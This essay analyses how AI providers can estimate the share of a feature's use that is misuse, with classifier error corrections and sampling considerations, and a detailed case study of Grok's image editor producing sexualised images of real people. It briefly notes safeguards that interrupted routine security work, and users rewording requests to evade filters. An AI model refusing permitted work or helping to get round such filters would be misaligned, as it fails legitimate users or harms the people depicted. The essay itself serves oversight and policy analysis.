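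The ratio probably also makes ChatGPT look better than it should, because scammers are harder to count than people who paste in a suspicious text message and ask whether it's a scam. OpenAI itself says that scammers mostly ask for simple things like translation, and a request to translate a friendly message into Spanish is hard to recognize as part of a scam.

In its September report, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were building software for armed drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work, and just one for weapons work, even though weapons work was the reason Anthropic was investigating the group. Anthropic defines disruption in its weapons cases as banning every account it can link to the people involved, so it presumably banned the other eight too.

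The other comparison comes closer to measuring what share of use is misuse, because Anthropic defined a group and a period in advance and reported the harmless work as well as the worrying work. Its staff examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both beneficial and harmful uses. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of worrying projects, and a group chosen for its links to hostile states can't represent scientists in general.

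### Why providers ban users and keep the capability

In most of these cases, the provider bans the accounts, improves its detection and shares what it learned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for that type of activity and passed technical indicators to its partners, while other programmers kept access to the tool.

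People who are banned can open new accounts. One operator was back within days of a ban, running a platform that gave researchers in blocked countries covert access to Claude. Removing a capability would stop such users from getting it from that provider, but providers rarely do this in general-purpose systems, because either misuse is too small a share of use to justify it or the capability earns too much money.

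A low share of misuse plausibly explains why providers ban accounts but keep offering help with programming and translation. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, but that is no reason for Anthropic to stop offering help with programming, because the same skills serve an enormous number of harmless projects. However, commercial interest would lead to the same decision. Programming tools bring in paying customers, while banning a scammer who signed up with a stolen credit card costs a provider almost nothing.

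The two explanations differ on whether a provider would restrict something that honest customers want. Anthropic has done this in biology, where its recent models restrict a wide range of questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. It did so as a precaution, without evidence that most of the people asking meant harm. In cybersecurity, it now blocks some requests and limits riskier work that defenders also do to a programme for verified professionals. Mishcon de Reya found in testing that the safeguards on one of Anthropic's newer models also interrupted routine security work. A company that cared only about this quarter's sales would probably not frustrate its customers this way, although a catastrophe traced to its model would also hurt its business.

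Severity seems to explain these restrictions better than the misuse share does. For the broadest capabilities, a low share is probably reason enough to keep them. For narrower ones, such as AI companions that other companies build into dating apps, neither the share nor the revenue is public, so outsiders can't rule out that providers decide based on revenue. Commercial interest may also affect what a provider counts as misuse. Distillation, one of Anthropic's seven harm areas, harms Anthropic most directly, though the company argues that the copied models lack its safeguards and therefore endanger other people.

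### What outsiders would need

To judge whether a provider was right to keep a feature, outsiders would need to know how many people used it and how many requests they made in the period covered. They would also need an estimate, from a random sample, of how much of that use was misuse, along with the sample's size and the classifier's error rates. A count of bans can't replace this estimate, because bans go up when a provider looks harder for misuse. Outsiders would still benefit from knowing the total number of bans alongside the number of published cases, how the provider chose those cases, and how many banned users came back.

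The report would also have to separate types of harm, such as model copying and fraud, and describe legitimate use, which threat-intelligence teams have little reason to study. If the photo-editing company announced only that it had banned 300 people for making fake nude images of classmates, readers couldn't tell whether those people were 1% of 30,000 users or 70% of 430.

Providers have a good reason to keep the details of how they catch misuse secret, since publishing them would help future attackers. Publishing the number of people who use a feature would reveal much less. A provider worried that competitors might use that number could publish only the percentage of them who misuse the feature and let an independent auditor check the underlying figures.

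## How to estimate the share of use that is harmful

With a random sample and a classifier whose error rates are known, a provider can estimate how much of a feature's use is misuse.

### Choosing the unit

A provider may choose a different response depending on whether it measures misuse as a share of users or a share of requests. Suppose a photo editor has 1,000 users. If, in a month, 100 of them each make 60 requests to undress strangers and the other 900 each make four ordinary requests, 62.5% of requests are misuse (6,000 of 9,600), but they come from only 10% of users.

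The share of users who misuse the feature is a reason to ban the 100 accounts. Changing the feature itself is justified by the share of requests, since most of them are for help abusing others. Once a filter is running, the share of outputs that are abusive matters too. If the filter refuses 5,000 of the 6,000 abusive requests, misuse falls to about 22% of the pictures produced, although people ask for abusive pictures as often as before.

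Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, counted both conversations and users. They sampled public conversations on the social network X in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% of these conversations resulted in sexualised images of real people, apparently without consent, and 4.2% of the people who requested images were responsible. Nine accounts produced a fifth of the cases, and banning them would have been an obvious first step. A rule against repeat offenders would have missed the 669 people who had one case each and together produced about 44% of the total.

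The share of users can also be much larger than the share of requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, presumably because these users also ask about other things, such as recipes and spreadsheets. The gap may be smaller for an image editor that is used to undress people in photos, because someone who comes to it for that may use it for nothing else.

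Social media companies often count views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that a hateful post seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the fraction of each day's views that went to content breaking a given rule. If one fake nude gets 910 views and nine ordinary pictures get ten each, misuse is 10% of pictures but 91% of views. Views are probably the closest of these units to harm, but the photo-editing company can't see who looks at a picture after the user saves it, and a picture can be enough for blackmail even if only two people ever see it.

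### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a harmful request, and its *specificity* is the probability that it leaves a harmless one alone. The share of requests it flags therefore has two parts:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace to a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease:

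true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. If it flags 2% of requests to one feature, the true share of harmful requests is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. If it flags 58% of requests to another, the true share is 0.57 / 0.89, or about 64%. For 10,000 requests to each feature, the counts would be roughly as follows.

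| | 2% flagged | 58% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 200 | 5,800 |
| Correct flags | 101 | 5,764 |
| False positives | 99 | 36 |
| Harmful requests missed | 11 | 640 |

Because of the base-rate effect, about half the flags are wrong where misuse is rare, but fewer than 1% are wrong where it is common.

A flagged request is therefore more likely to be abusive on a feature that people mostly misuse. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would block about 160 abusive requests for each honest one on the second feature, but only about one for each honest one on the first. An honest request would still have a 1% chance of being blocked on either feature, so the swimwear shop could expect to have a few blocked if it sends hundreds.

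Computer security had this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well a system can detect intruders. Fontana and colleagues also encountered many false alarms. Their model flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526 of those flags (58%).

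A company can make the same mistakes look common or rare by changing the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten of the items it removed from Facebook and Instagram was removed in error, but that these mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all items people had produced. We can use the first figure to judge how far to trust a removal, and the second to estimate how likely an ordinary post is to be removed by mistake.

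The uncorrected figure can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect classifier overstates a low share and understates a high one. For the classifier above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true share of about 9%. Above that, misses outnumber false positives, and a flagged share of 45.5% corresponds to a true share of 50%. A feature can therefore be mostly misused even if the classifier flags slightly less than half its requests. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on "skills" for AI agents, the correction moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because that classifier's errors cancel out at about 25% (its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%).

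### How far to trust the correction

The formula treats the error rates as known, but the provider has to estimate them from examples that people have labelled. When misuse is rare, a small error in the specificity can make the estimated share badly wrong. If the true specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.99, a flagged share of 2% would be consistent with no misuse. Even if staff estimated the 0.99 by checking 1,000 harmless requests, the true share could plausibly be between 0.4% and 1.8%.

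At a flagged share of 58%, the same mistake about specificity hardly matters, but a mistake about sensitivity does. If the classifier caught only 80% of harmful requests, the true share would be 72%, not 64%. The company would still conclude that most use is misuse. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to find out which error rate adds more uncertainty, then labelling more of the examples used to estimate that rate.

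Edwards and colleagues describe a medical case in which a correction relied on too few examples. A rapid test found HIV in 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, and correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%. But the estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 women without HIV. The corrected rate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

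A weak classifier shrinks the denominator of the formula, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. With a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.6 each, the denominator is 0.2, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by five points.

A provider learns very little when a classifier with poor sensitivity flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge meant to spot defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. On one part of the data it flagged nothing, so its rate there could not be corrected for missed defects. Where such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share might be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is rough because the sensitivity was measured per pattern, while the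 correction formula needs it per turn of conversation. A provider would make the same mistake by measuring sensitivity per user and applying it to requests.

The labelled examples also have to resemble the data the classifier will be used on. Fontana and colleagues tested their model on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not, although unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by about 18 to one in the full data. The model missed fewer than 2% of the real cases in this sample, so they conclude that missed cases are probably few. But a single missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations would stand for about 470 in the full data, nearly a third as many as the reviewer confirmed. The real share could then be about 4%.

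### Errors the formula cannot correct

The correction accounts only for requests that the classifier mislabels. It doesn't fix an unrepresentative sample or a classifier that measures something other than harmful use.

Outsiders usually have to work from what a service displays publicly. Fontana and colleagues could study only Grok's public replies on X, so their estimate excludes private use. They also lost 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. Even if all of those had been abusive, the estimate would have risen only to about 5.8%. Nobody can similarly limit the error from leaving out private use, since abuse may be less common in public because people are more cautious there, or more common because some enjoy humiliating someone in front of an audience.

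A provider can also sample private use, but its estimate will be wrong in a similar way if it samples only complaints or requests that a filter has already flagged. A bigger sample doesn't fix this. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found large errors in a survey with about 250,000 responses a week. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey in India with about 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, while a better-designed one with about 2,700 was off by 14.

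Automated requests can change the misuse share without any change in the abuse. If the swimwear shop connects its catalogue to the photo editor and a script sends 6,400 requests in a month, misuse falls from 62.5% of requests to 37.5%, even though users are making fake nudes of just as many women. Repeated attempts inflate the share, since a user who dislikes the first fake nude may ask for five more of the same woman. The company can detect both problems by also counting distinct photographs and reporting automated traffic separately.

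Some definitions include harmless use. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted pictures of people in "minimal attire", which is a sensible warning sign but would include nearly everything the swimwear shop makes. Other definitions are too narrow. The photo-editing company might have asked its classifier, "Does this request ask to remove a real person's clothes?" Only 42% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved removing clothes or otherwise exposing more of the body. Users also asked for transparent fabric, a bunny costume, larger breasts or a sexual pose. A classifier that followed this question exactly would miss most of the confirmed cases, yet its measured sensitivity would look excellent if staff used the same question to label the test examples.

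Legal definitions don't match providers' definitions. In 2024, German police received 205,728 reports of suspected child abuse material and other online abuse of minors from an American clearinghouse. Only 106,353 of them concerned crimes under German law, according to the country's interior ministry, federal criminal police and child-abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other reports may still be accurate and concern harmful activity, but a provider that counted every report as a crime would get nearly twice the number that concerned crimes under German law.

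Reviewers can also start applying a definition differently while its wording stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the measured share of Instagram views that were of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

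Consent is even harder to judge, because the picture usually doesn't show it. Fontana and colleagues looked for clues in the wording of requests. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture, and excluding those cases lowered the estimate only from 3.05% to 2.94%. Wording is weak evidence, since anyone can write "me", but excluding such requests could change the conclusion for a feature that people often use to edit their own pictures. If 64% of requests ask for nudity and a quarter of those are about the user's own body, the misuse share falls from 64% to 48%, which is less than half. The company should then report both figures and say that it doesn't know whether most use is misuse.

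Users who hide their purpose lower the classifier's sensitivity, often after the company has measured it. Suppose that 64% of requests are abusive and the company announces a filter. Users learn new wording, and sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The classifier now flags about 20% of requests, and the correction, which still uses the old sensitivity, puts the abusive share at 21%. The company would report that misuse had fallen by two thirds when it was still 64%. It can avoid this error by regularly having people check new requests that the classifier did not flag.

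Finally, a short surge can account for most of the use in a longer period. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in nine days and then more than 4.4 million in the next nine. An average over all 18 days would mostly reflect the surge, which supplied about 93% of the images, while an average over a year could hide it. Daily figures better show whether the company faces an emergency or a settled pattern of use. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, the daily share was mostly in the low single digits but once rose slightly above 6%.

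### Sampling error is usually the smaller problem

For a simple random sample of n requests in which a share p is misuse, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20,000 requests and a share of 65%, the margin is 0.7 percentage points either way, and quadrupling the sample would only halve it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that about 65% of Grok's images during the surge were sexualised. Conger and colleagues' deliberately cautious estimate, which counted only images of women, was at least 41%. The 24-point difference is more than 30 times the margin of error. Random errors tend to cancel out as a sample grows, but a definition that includes ordinary swimwear inflates the share by the same amount whatever the sample size.

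Sampling error matters more when misuse is rare. If the true share were 0.1%, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 20 harmful requests, and the estimate could come out at 0.06% or 0.14%. Pinterest reduces this error by sampling suspicious content more often and giving it correspondingly less weight in the estimate. If the photo-editing company sampled suspicious requests ten times as often, each would count for a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's samples then contained 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling. They also found that uncertainty about how to apply a rule often causes more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does, and labelling more content doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

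### What to record before calling a feature mostly misused

A provider needs a written record that someone else could use to repeat the estimate. For the photo editor, it might look like this.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Requests, with the shares of users and outputs alongside |
| Definition | Asks to make a real person look naked, nearly naked or sexually posed, with no sign that it is the user's own picture |
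| Period | 1–28 March, with a figure for each day |
| Sample | 20,000 requests drawn at random from all use of the editor, with automated traffic marked |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.99, with their margins of error and the classifier version |
| Human check | 200 flagged and 200 unflagged requests, chosen at random |

People disagree about such pictures too, so more than one person should do the human check. When three members of the Delft team that studied Grok labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or whether it was intimate. Fontana and colleagues had only one person review the 2,643 flagged conversations, to spare others from seeing disturbing images. A provider has the same reason to keep the check small, and another is that the women in the pictures are unlikely to want more strangers looking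 at them.

A small check is enough when misuse is common. If the classifier flags 58% of requests, reviewers can expect to confirm nearly all of the 200 flagged requests as harmful and to find about 30 harmful ones among the 200 unflagged requests. Weighting the two groups by their share of all requests gives a misuse share of about 64%, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. But if the classifier flags only 2%, the 200 unflagged requests will probably contain no harmful ones, and reviewers would need to check about 900 to expect to find one.

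## Grok's image editor: a feature measured while it was being misused

In the winter of 2025–26, several outside groups collected data on the image editor in Grok, xAI's chatbot, while people were using it to undress strangers in photos. Elon Musk's xAI also owned the social network X. A user there could reply to someone's photo with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's public account would post the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and everyone else could see it.

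### From launch to restriction

Users had been asking Grok to undress people since at least May 2025. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's own website that allowed adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics. On X, requests to undress people increased throughout December. The editing feature that made this much easier launched on 29 December, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

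On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the editor surged. Figures that Conger and colleagues published in The New York Times imply that the account went from about 35,000 images a day to nearly 490,000. The day before Musk's post, according to AI Forensics' timeline, the Grok account had apologised for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. A chatbot wrote the apology, so it doesn't prove that anyone at xAI had noticed the problem, but anyone there could have read it.

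The company restricted the editor twice in January, and sources differ by a day on both dates. Conger and colleagues say that X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January, while AI Forensics and Holyrood say 9 January. The second restriction stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Holyrood dates it to 14 January and AI Forensics to 15 January. Reuters (2026) reported that the company announced it "late on Wednesday", the 14th, when it was probably already Thursday in Europe. Time zones may also explain the other difference.

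### Why the estimates range from 41% to 85%

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, gave the first large-scale estimate. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the Grok account had made for 8,500 users, without selecting for content, and used one of Google's models to check each for people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model flagged 53% of the images.

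Conger and colleagues ran two models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their minimum estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised.

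Two other estimates were higher. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, followed the account for 24 hours and classified 85% of its images as sexualised. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined a sample of users' requests and found that nearly three quarters were for non-consensual changes to the clothing of real women or minors.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
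| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | Images of anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudified images | 85% |
| Trinity College Dublin | Reported on 8 January | Requests to alter the clothing of real women or minors | Nearly 75% |

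Much of the difference between the estimates comes from whom each group counted. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. Applying that share to the 53% gives about 43% for women alone, close to The New York Times' figure. If the same proportion held for CCDH's sample, its 65% would fall to about 53%. The remaining gap of 12 points probably reflects what each group considered sexual. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, whereas a model that classifies pictures as sexual or not may exclude ordinary swimsuits.

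The sampling period alone doesn't explain why the estimates differ. Bouchaud's sample ends a day after the surge began, so its figure would be too low for January if sexual requests became more common as the trend spread. But the lowest estimate, from Conger and colleagues, comes entirely from images posted during the surge.

Oh's figure may be so high because of how the images were collected. Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which at 85% implies a total of roughly 190,000 images that day, far below the surge's daily average of nearly 490,000. Unless that day was unusually quiet, Oh's collection missed more than half of the account's output, and the 85% share would be too high if the missing images were less often sexualised. The Trinity figure needn't match any of the others because it comes from a sample of requests, including some that never produced an image.

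CCDH's random sample is the best of these designs for estimating a share, although its definition is broad. Bouchaud's sample was large but not random. The manual check covered only 100 images, so its result could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

The counts of images of children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Bouchaud, checking by hand, found 30 images of young or very young girls and women in minimal attire among a similar number of pictures. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes CCDH's 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's definition included swimwear, so some of those pictures may not meet the legal definition in every country, though they would still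 be a reason for any provider to act.

### What the figures say about consent

None of the image counts directly measures what share of use was misuse, because some people may have asked for sexualised pictures of themselves. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented.

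In Bouchaud's data, about 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. About 93% of all calls to Grok therefore came from someone replying to another person's post. This figure includes questions as well as image requests, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its photograph. Even so, the figure makes it unlikely that most people were editing pictures of themselves.

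If nearly all the sexualised images were non-consensual, most use of the editor during the surge was misuse by CCDH's estimate. The New York Times' estimate would fall short of half, but it is a deliberate minimum and leaves out men. The editor was therefore plausibly mostly misused in early January, though nobody outside the company has established this.

xAI could also have made the misuse look rarer by measuring it as a share of all posts calling on Grok, instead of a share of the images it produced. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of those posts asked for an image. If about half of the resulting images showed people in minimal attire, they would account for only about 13% of all calls. xAI could then have said, correctly, that most people used the Grok account for something else.

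### A sample that contains only abuse

*Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, analysed 1,625 edit requests from a single hour on 7 January. Of the 1,168 requests about women, 98% were sexualised, as were 66% of the 457 about men. Overall, about 89% were sexualised, which looks like the highest estimate of all.

Like the figures from Anthropic's study of banned accounts, however, CIR's findings don't show what share of use was misuse, because CIR used themes and keywords to find abusive requests. CIR acknowledges this selection bias and presents its findings as indicative.

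The sample still shows what the abuse looked like and how a provider could have stopped it. More than half of the requests repeated the same or similar wording, whose only purpose was to nudify or degrade someone. A filter for those phrases could have quickly blocked many of these requests, with little effect on people who wanted a different background or coat. Users would have found new wording, as CIR expects, so the company would have had to keep updating the filter.

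A filter for nudity alone would miss many of the requests about men, which asked for the man to look fat or "gross", to wear a humiliating outfit, or to resemble an ethnic caricature. Those pictures could harm someone without showing any skin, and they might not be included in any of the percentages in the table.

### What the restrictions changed

The paywall changed who made the images. According to AI Forensics, verified users, who on X are generally paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly.

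A paywall can reduce the amount of abuse without changing the misuse share. If subscribers had carried on as before and nobody else had signed up, the account would have produced 78% fewer images, but the same proportion of them could have been abusive. AI Forensics objected that X was making money from the capability instead of removing it. CIR saw an advantage, since someone who has given billing details is easier to identify and finds it harder to return after a ban. This helps only if the company uses the details to hold people to account.

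AI Forensics also found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This is the clearest published sign that the restrictions on X worked, but it's hard to tell which one caused the fall. X announced its block on revealing clothing late on 14 January, after AI Forensics had recorded most or all of the fall. The company may have switched the block on before announcing it, or quietly added other filters. Some users may also have lost interest, or become nervous once governments started investigating.

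The block was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that after it took effect, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X also announced geoblocking, which would prevent users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. AI Forensics' figures don't separate the effect of geoblocking from that of the other measures.

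A provider that stops new abuse still has to find and delete the images that are already public. CCDH found that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, Holyrood reports. The company had posted the images through its own account.

The separate Grok app and website remained more permissive than the account on X. After X introduced its paywall, CIR found that the website still required no login, payment or proof of age. A CIR staff member used it to edit a childhood picture of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini. AI Forensics found that on 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. It also analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics doesn't explain in its brief how it selected those conversations,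 so we can't use them to estimate how common such use was.

Someone blocked on X could therefore use another product from the same company. The fall to below 10% covers only the public account, and it would look the same whether users had stopped or had moved to the website. xAI could have found out which had happened by comparing its own logs, at least for people logged in to both X and the website.

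By 19 March, the company had also put image generation on the app and website behind a paywall. Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women despite the restrictions.

### Bad users or a bad design

On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. AI Forensics notes that xAI's terms similarly make users responsible for what the system produces. In November, the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the company also said it takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

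The company's critics blame Grok's design. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote in a lawsuit that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". According to the lawsuit, Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Jones argues that most major AI developers designed their products to prevent sexualised images. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

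The company is right that users chose the victims and typed the instructions, and that they can be guilty of a crime even if the tool made it easy. But its description of bad actors finding ways to misuse the tool doesn't fit the evidence well. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked without anyone having to get around a safeguard. Bouchaud's sample alone involved 8,500 users. Not all of them were abusive, but about half of the images showed people in minimal attire, so the problem is very unlikely to have been confined to a few determined offenders.

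Some of the critics' evidence is weak. Marketing a "spicy" product doesn't prove that xAI wanted its editor used to undress real people, because a provider can refuse those requests and still allow adult pictures of invented characters. Providers also commonly assume good intent to avoid refusing harmless requests, though that assumption is much riskier in an editor that accepts photographs of strangers and publishes the results.

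The company introduced the paywall eight or nine days after the surge began and announced the block about two weeks after. The account had produced more than four million images before the first restriction. The response might have been quick for a large company that had to design a new safeguard, but switching off editing for a few days would not have required new technology.

### Investigations and lawsuits

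Some governments acted before the company's second restriction. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by 1 February, in Malaysia's case after X added safeguards. French prosecutors opened an investigation on 2 January, searched X's Paris offices a month later and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

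The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened an investigation later that month. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". On 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle still described the investigation as undecided.

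The British regulator Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and on 14 October published an update that covered it (Ofcom, 2026). Investigators in Britain and the EU face the same gap. In January, AI Forensics wrote that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's separate app and website, and CIR wrote that Britain's Online Safety Act appeared to cover such tools only when they were part of a service where other people could see the results. These rules therefore applied most strongly to the version of Grok that the company had restricted most.

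California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop generating such images. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about them. A week later, 35 attorneys general jointly asked, among other things, that all X users be able to control whether Grok may edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. That would address consent more directly than any of X's restrictions, but it wouldn't protect someone whose picture another person had posted.

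Several people also sued, including three teenagers from Tennessee, the British member of parliament Jess Asato, and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. The city of Baltimore sued in March.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and any profits the companies made from the alleged violations, and Oregon seeks something similar. Rankin reports that Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards, partly because X announced changes in January while people could still make the images on the app and website. X's announcement, as quoted by Conger and colleagues, concerned prompts to Grok's account on X, which did largely stop producing bikini pictures. The court may therefore have to decide whether an accurate statement about one product can mislead consumers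 when another product still makes the images.

New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint that also names Musk personally (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, including children. It wants civil penalties of $5,000 for each wilful violation (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*). The states still have to prove their allegations.

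### What the company could have known, and when

xAI had better evidence than any of the outsiders. It had every request, including those made in private on the app and website, and it knew which ones had produced a picture. It could also check automatically whether the person asking for an edit had posted the original photograph. That check wouldn't settle consent, but it would have separated most people editing their own holiday pictures from people editing a stranger's.

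Before the surge, the company had warnings, but misuse may not yet have made up most of the editor's use. Requests to undress women had been public since May, and the apology of 28 December concerned children. Bouchaud's 53% doesn't show that the editor was already mostly producing such pictures at Christmas. The sample starts on 25 December, but the account's output jumped on the 31st, so most of the images probably come from the sample's last two days.

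By 1 January, the company could have estimated the share of sexualised pictures by labelling a random sample of 400 images, which a few employees could do in a day. The margin of error would have been about five percentage points, so if the true share was anywhere near the outsiders' estimates, the sample would have shown that sexualised pictures were a large part of the editor's output. Bouchaud began collecting public data on 2 January, and AI Forensics published the results on 5 January, after which the company no longer needed to do its own count.

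Staff were watching usage at the time. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history, Conger and colleagues report. He did not mention the images. The paywall came two or three days later.

The courts will have to determine what the company knew. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to making such images, but Bot Mutiny points out that the state's announcement doesn't date the warnings. If any of them came before the December launch, the company knew about the risk before it had any data from the new feature.

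## When the harm justifies withdrawing a feature

Even if xAI had known on 1 January exactly what share of Grok's pictures was abusive, it would have needed more information to decide whether to switch the image editor off. The decision also depended on how much harm each abusive picture did, what other users would lose without the editor, and what they and the abusers would do instead.

### A threshold for withdrawal

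Let p be the misuse share of requests, H the average harm of one misuse and B the average benefit of one legitimate use, measured on the same scale. If everyone simply stopped when the feature disappeared, withdrawing it would prevent harm of pH per request and destroy a benefit of (1 − p)B. But some people will go elsewhere. If a part d of the blocked misuse moves to other tools, withdrawal prevents only the remaining 1 − d. If a part s of the blocked legitimate use finds a substitute, honest users lose only the remaining 1 − s. Withdrawal therefore does more good than harm when

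p(1 − d)H > (1 − p)(1 − s)B

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives p × [(1 − d)H + (1 − s)B] > (1 − s)B, so the misuse share has to exceed a threshold, p*:

p* = (1 − s)B / [(1 − s)B + (1 − d)H]

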